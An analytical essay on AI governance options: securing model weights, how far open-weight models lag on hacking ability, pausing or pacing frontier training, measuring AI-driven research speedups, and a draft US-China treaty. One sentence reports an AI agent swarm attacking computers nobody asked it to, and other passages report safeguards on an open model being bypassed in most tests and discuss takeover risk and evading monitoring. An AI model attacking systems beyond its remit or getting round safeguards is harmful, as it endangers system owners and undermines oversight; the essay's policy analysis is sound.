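Keeping a model's weights secret has a clearer hard closure than any other way of restraining AI, because a developer that loses control of the weights can't regain it. By contrast, a government that has let too many chips through can tighten its export controls the following year. Secrecy usually becomes much less important within months, however, because somebody publishes the weights of another model that is about as capable.

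The window for keeping a capability from spreading opens when a developer first trains a model that has it and closes when someone openly releases an equivalent model. By then, a developer has usually trained a more capable model, which opens a new window for the capabilities it adds.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. People can then remove the safeguards and run the model on computers that nobody monitors. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

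The file is also easy to store. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which many laptops can hold. Running such a model takes data-centre chips, but this obstacle shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

If a thief keeps stolen weights private, as a government with a lead over its rivals might, the theft does less damage than a public release because criminals still lack the model. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

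A developer that trains a model, decides it is too dangerous and deletes it cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy. Ordinary training runs many instances of the weights on different chips and saves snapshots throughout, so many copies exist before any release. The developer's own records are weak evidence because it is the party best placed to keep a hidden copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

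South Africa could satisfy inspectors because its operating records showed how much uranium it had enriched. Copying model weights takes almost no effort and leaves no such total to check, so a developer that has deleted every copy has no comparable way to prove it.

Barnett therefore wants governments to monitor inference at any developer that trains such a model, and to keep watching for leaks. This could still fail if a copy got out before monitoring began. He concludes that not training the model at all would cost far less.

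### The five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
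| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) translates the top level into 43 controls, which build on an existing US government catalogue. The first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead. A company can cut the number of employees with access to the weights in a week, but it cannot quickly move its training into a building designed to resist a foreign intelligence agency. Even a company that meets the standard would have security that could only "plausibly" defeat such an agency.

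It is hard to tell what security level anyone has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies do not publicly state their level, and that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to scale this back. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections for Claude Opus 4 that were meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states, which is roughly level 3. Governments say little about how well they could protect weights themselves.

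The top level was evidently still some way off in 2026, since the standard's target for reaching it is 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get there, which suggests that companies were not about to do so alone.

### Working backwards from the model

If level 5 takes N years to build and a developer will begin training the first model that needs it at time T, work has to start by T − N. T is the start of training rather than the release date, because a partly trained model can already be worth stealing.

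The standard came out in March 2026, so its target implies that N is between just under two and just under four years. N could well be longer, because construction projects often run late. If N is three years, a developer that began in March 2026 would be ready in March 2029, and one that expects to need level 5 at the start of 2028 should have begun at the start of 2025.

A developer that is unsure about T should plan for an early date rather than its median estimate, which means starting the security work even sooner. It could instead postpone training until the security is ready, which amounts to a pause for that one developer.

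Three years of building can be worthwhile even if each model's weights stay valuable for only a few months, because the same buildings and staff would protect each new model in turn. A short window also makes each model easier to protect. Suppose a state's top-priority effort has a 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years, with the same risk every month. Over five months, the risk is about 4.5%. A developer that has to keep one model secret for five months can therefore accept defences that would probably fail over a decade.

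### How far open models lag

The length of the window depends mostly on how soon open-weight developers catch up, and estimates of their lag range from three to ten months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For the period since January 2026, it puts the average at four months, or 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, estimates based on public tests understate how long the window is.

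AISI runs its own tests of hacking ability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on short, narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, though AISI trusts this result less because it comes from fewer tests. Together, the results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, but matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

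The lag in hacking seems to have shrunk, while the lag in general ability grew slightly. The differences are small enough that they may come from the choice of tests. A planner who needs a single estimate could use four to seven months, but should not count on the upper end.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated software exploits on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

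The lag was hard to estimate for Mythos because the model was unusually far ahead. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) found that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If open developers had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have matched Mythos between March and June 2027. AISI had warned that its measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

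In June, Andrew Strait of AISI said open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counted from the April announcement, that lag suggested open models would match the announced system between early September and early November.

At the end of July, this point of no return still looked distant. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about to become the strongest open-weight model for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The best closed models could take full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack, the best closed models averaged 28.5 completed steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17, though it completed the whole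 attack in one of ten attempts.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and the weights were public by September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived". The window had lasted about five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and somewhat longer from the end of its training. This was within Strait's estimate, at the early end.

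GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as close to the older model but not level with it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counted back from October, when the estimate was published, it is March or April. Five months may therefore be slightly too short.

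Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The developer therefore partly decides when the window closes, and a longer delay would have kept it open longer.

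Z.ai also said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had described the same weakness in open models generally. Screening and monitoring work only while the developer controls access, and people who have the weights can often reverse the training.

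A new window opened on 5 November 2026, when OpenAI gave approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between early March and early June 2027.

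### Did the five months matter?

Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations in Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On this view, secrecy is meant to give defenders time, and nobody expects it to last. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

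His original argument has a gap because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months looking for flaws with a comparable model. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what an April release would have done. "Black October" is ambiguous too, since more disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, which was the purpose of the head start. We would get much better evidence by counting successful attacks and separating those on flaws that defenders had already fixed from those on flaws they had missed.

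After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a fix and get users to install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The preparation time therefore has to cover all three steps. If finding the flaw takes one month, writing the fix takes one month and getting users to install it takes two, a five-month window leaves a month to spare. A hospital that needs six months to install an update would still be exposed when the window closes.

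### The case for open release

AISI lists several benefits of open weights that a closed model cannot fully match. Users can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheaper. A long run in one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though attackers can save money this way too.

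Defenders who aren't invited to a programme like Glasswing can also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

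Both could be right about different users. A technology company with its own security team gains from an open model almost immediately, while a hospital mostly depends on other people's fixes. That favours releasing weights late over never releasing them. Waiting six months delays the benefits but keeps the choice open. The argument for waiting is weaker when an equivalent model is already open, because another one adds little risk. It is much stronger for a capability that nobody can prepare for in a few months, such as help with a biological weapon, where there may be no equivalent of a software update.

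### What secure weights leave exposed

Even perfect security would have preserved only the option of containing Mythos Preview itself, because nobody needed to steal it to build GLM-5.3. Other developers can train an equivalent themselves, and they do so faster if they learn how the leading companies work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so it cannot be isolated in one file. Some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation.

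Distillation also gets around weight security, because a company that sells access to its model has to send customers outputs, which can be used to train another model. If the effect that DeepSeek researchers estimated for Chinese models also held for open-weight ones, preventing distillation could add three to six months to each window, which no improvement in weight security would do.

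## Pausing or slowing frontier training

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop another developer from training an equivalent. A pause would stop training among the developers it covers, and a slowdown (often called "pacing") would limit how quickly their models improve. The time gained is useful only if something else, such as safety research, security or the law, catches up. People who favour slowing down therefore disagree about when to begin.

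### Was 2023 too early?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading developer stopped. The signatories had wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and had wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly.

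Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that this pause would have made little sense. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so researchers could learn little from them about how stronger models might go wrong. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

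Two developments changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents also attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

On this account, the window for a useful pause opened some time after 2023. That is right for research that needs capable models. If a six-month pause in 2023 had delayed every later model by six months, researchers would still have had the same time with each model before its successor arrived. But some work takes years whatever the models can do, such as passing a law or building a data centre that can resist a foreign intelligence agency, and a pause in 2023 would have left six more months for it. The signatories wanted the time mainly for rules and audits, which answers Amodei's question about what to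 do with it. It is fair to doubt that anyone would have used the time that way, since nearly four years later the United States still has no federal law that limits training.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes building the ability to slow or stop AI development from using it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues that if some stage of AI development needs more time than competition allows, a society that cannot slow down has no plan for surviving that stage. He therefore favors building this ability before anyone knows whether it will be needed. It loses its value if it takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about achieving this in practice, and he worries that restraint could concentrate power or benefit authoritarian governments.

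In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request for the means to slow development is much closer to Carlsmith's position than to the immediate stop that the 2023 signatories wanted.

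In November, Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He instead wants legislation that sets speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people.

A strict enough speed limit is a pause for any company that has reached it, so the two measures differ less than their names suggest. "Infeasible" may also be too strong. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. If that is right, the obstacles are political will and foreign competition, and the option is in soft closure at most. Amodei also has a commercial reason to prefer the milder measure,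 because he runs one of the companies that a pause would stop.

### Why a limit on large training runs loses force

The closing variable for a pause is the degree to which AI automates AI research and development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the connection by splitting a model's "effective compute" into two factors:

E = C × M

C is training compute, and M is a multiplier for algorithmic progress. A government can cap C by limiting the size of training runs, but M keeps growing as long as research continues.

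Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and methods improve threefold every year. After one year, a training run at the cap achieves as much as a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have at the start. If AI researchers make methods improve three times as fast, three years of progress fit into one, and the gain after a year is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27-fold. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to a twenty-seventh of its original level within twelve months, and it would soon be trying to police clusters of a few thousand chips. Carlsmith points out that any computing power that escapes the restraint becomes more dangerous as methods improve, and that research on methods is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

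These numbers are invented, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP would already be too high to stop many frontier models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that, often much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports this and also reports three models that Anthropic has not released, dating from August, September and November. The November model scores well above the company's best public one. A pause that covered only releases would therefore let a developer keep using its strongest models for research.

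Research on methods still needs computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics in which labour and computing power matter equally:

speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If AI multiplies the labour by nine and the compute stays the same, discovery goes three times as fast. By the same formula, a regulator could bring discovery back to its old speed by cutting the compute for experiments to a ninth. A smaller cut might be enough in practice, since the AIs doing the research also run on chips. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research should therefore stay effective for longer than a limit on the size of any single training run.

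Several of the AI Futures Project's proposals work this way. The simplest would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which amounts to a pause. A milder version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and code of their safety research, so they would have no reason to disguise other research as safety work, because competitors would benefit from it too. Another proposal would let companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors, at perhaps 1% a month, but it needs the most preparation.

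The group thinks auditors with an employee's access could enforce the compute shares, and that whistleblower protections alone might be enough if penalties were harsh. During a pause, companies could still generate and store training data for later, and people could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how far automation has gone comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its evaluators worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about 2.5 full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

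METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

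METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want to publish a recipe for faster AI research. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the two points that matter most for a pause, the share of the acceleration due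 to AI and the absence of bottlenecks.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work. If better methods account for half of normal progress and compute for the other half, doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires methods to improve three times as fast. If methods account for two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Under the square-root formula, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times.

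Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. The two figures are surprisingly consistent, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI systems are far better now, but the trial is still a reason to give little weight to the staff's figure.

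Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

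By November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of exactly two, so the data cannot show whether the company had reached it. This gives the company considerable freedom to decide when it has, and a law that used the same threshold would have the same weakness unless it also specified who makes the estimate and how.

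### How soon AI could take over the research

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

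They interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026, and they do not know why the model was wrong. They tried several simpler methods, and most of these also pointed to 2027.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them extrapolate data from the same company and METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was a one-off burst, most of the methods would give dates that are too early. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

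The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz updated less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than the early forecasts allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

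### A law that starts after eighteen months

The draft SAFE AI Act, now under discussion in Congress, shows how much lead time matters. It would let the US government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress passed it in early February 2027, which would be very fast for a discussion draft, those measures would take effect in August 2028.

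If the option closes when a superhuman AI researcher arrives, the latest date for passing the law is the arrival date minus the delay. The table applies this calculation to the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, with "late 2027" read as December and "mid-2028" as July.

| Basis of the forecast | Forecast arrival | Latest passage with an 18-month delay | Latest passage with a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
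| Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | August 2025 | November 2026 |
| Trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | December 2027 | June 2026 | September 2027 |
| Trend in the speedup that staff report | July 2028 | January 2027 | April 2028 |

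A law passed in February 2027 with an 18-month delay would come too late in every row, though by only a month in the last. The dates are central forecasts, so they give roughly even odds of being in time. An 80% chance would require an earlier date.

The arrival of automated AI research is only an approximate date for when the option to pause closes. The day after a company automated its research, the government could still order it to switch off its data centres. But the order would have to be much broader, because ordinary limits on training would do little, and officials would have less time between generations of models. Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe by then, and that companies are not on track to make the AI doing the research safe. A pause that began afterwards might therefore leave a rival with the recipe, or start when a badly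 aligned AI was already running the research.

The forecasts could also be wrong in the other direction. If automated research arrives in 2032, an 18-month delay does no harm, and a rule that Congress rushed through in 2027 might hold back useful research for years. Congress can protect itself against both errors by letting the government impose a temporary pause from the day the law passes, under conditions the law sets out, and allowing 18 months for the permanent system of audits and limits. The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's plan, with all compute going to customers, would suit the temporary pause because it needs little preparation.

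The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids the delay because it is voluntary. Amodei notes that it recommends steps similar to his first proposal, that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November. A law with an 18-month delay could not have produced that access before the spring of 2028.

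But a company that volunteers can also withdraw, most likely when it falls behind or is about to overtake a competitor. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a single defection from an agreement between companies could send everyone back to racing. Competitors may not be allowed to agree on a slower pace, and Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination to need government support for legal reasons. Evaluators inside a company can find out how fast it is moving, as METR did, without having any power to slow it down. The accord can therefore cover the months before a law takes effect, but only for companies that want to cooperate.

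### What should trigger a limit

A law or agreement that slows AI development needs a measure of how far development has gone. The obvious measure is the size of the training run, but it doesn't capture improvements in methods. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

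Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, and e raised to that number is its perplexity. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about two, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A lower loss means better predictions. More compute and better methods both reduce the loss, so a limit on loss would cover improvements from better methods that a limit on compute would not.

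Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68–0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until people can better understand and monitor AI. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

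OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A developer would take eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one. Developers who waited until 0.70 to start improving monitoring would therefore have very little time before reaching the bottom of Pachocki's range.

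On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for several OpenAI models:

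| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily manipulate the number. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks developers could, while giving up almost nothing, change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is just as capable.

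Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk that models pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan also warns that developers held at the limit could use the time to find better training methods.

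Losses are also hard to compare between companies, even if everyone is honest. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but companies would also have to test on the same text, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. A shared text would have to stay out of everyone's training data, or models would score well because they had seen it.

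Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The research speedup is what actually determines when the option closes, but it takes the longest to measure. METR needed eleven weeks at one company and still could not tell whether the speedup was more or less than twofold. Overall capability is easier to test, but only once the model exists, when the company may already be using it internally. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, before the later stages of training have added any capability. Loss is therefore more useful as an early warning than as the limit itself, and it would be unwise to let a company continue merely because its loss is high.

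### What happens when a pause ends

Some opponents fear that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities once it ended. Chips keep accumulating while training is paused, and developers can use them all at once when it resumes. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder", and Carlsmith worries about its effect on a society that has not adapted to the accumulated progress.

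Suppose that available compute doubles every year, and that methods improve threefold a year without a pause but only 1.5-fold a year during one. After a two-year pause, the first new model could have 2² × 1.5² = 9 times the effective compute of the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached 2² × 3² = 36 times by the same date. The pause therefore slows AI down, but it also compresses into one step a ninefold increase that would normally take about fifteen months and include several models. People lose the chance to learn from those intermediate models, which on Amodei's argument is the main purpose of a pause. If research on methods continued at full speed, the whole 36-fold increase would come at once, and the pause would be counterproductive for this purpose.

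The objection is a good one against a pause that simply expires, but much weaker if the rules also cover how training resumes. A limit of one doubling of effective compute every six months would spread the ninefold increase over about nineteen months. The government would have to enforce this limit after the pause, when companies will have the most to gain from ignoring it. The AI Futures Project thinks the danger is greater for an international agreement, which could last for years, than for an American one. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so a pause by the United States alone would probably be short.

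The opposite fear is that AI development would never recover from a pause. A writer using the name wolajacy argued in November 2026 that a pause could end investment for good. Companies are paying for data centres with money from investors who expect rapid progress. If progress stopped and nobody knew for how long, those investors might leave, suppliers might cancel new factories, and researchers might find other work. Paused projects are sometimes never finished, as with the two large nuclear reactors that North Korea stopped building during the freeze of the 1990s. For anyone who expects AI to cure diseases, permanently losing investment would be a serious harm.

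The two fears partly conflict, because one assumes that chips keep piling up and the other that people stop buying them. Which is more realistic depends on the length of the pause. Chips already on order would still arrive during a six-month pause, and few investors would abandon a data centre that would soon be useful again. In an open-ended pause they might well abandon it, which would make the jump at the end smaller. A rule that sends all compute to customers would protect investment by keeping revenue coming in, but that revenue would also pay for the chips that make a jump possible.

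Past pauses in developing a technology have been followed by both growth and decline. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most resumed under safety rules after a conference early the next year. The biotechnology industry grew up soon afterwards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, and utilities ordered almost none for the next three decades. But orders had collapsed before the accident, so the licensing pause explains little of that decline. The biologists' case is also an imperfect guide to AI, because they had no expensive factories standing idle.

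Even a collapse in investment would probably not end AI development permanently. The published methods, the chips and the models that people already use would survive, and investors could return if a government set clear terms for restarting. A pause with a fixed length and a published condition for resuming would make their return much easier than one that officials extend a few months at a time.

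## A verified US–China agreement on AI training

If only American companies stop training, the AI Futures Project expects Chinese developers to catch up in about a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate around six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, they expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A long pause therefore requires an agreement between the two countries that others eventually join. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check how the other uses its chips. Such an agreement fails once somebody can train a dangerous model on chips the inspectors don't know about.

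### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which may take decades. Its central rules limit the size of training runs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only methods from an approved list |
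| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer could not train it again under these rules. People could keep using it and other existing models.

Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The draft rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, one chip does this much in a year:

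0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

Sixteen chips perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so they would need five years to reach the banned level of 10^24. The limit on cluster size therefore makes an illegal training run very slow outside the monitored sites.

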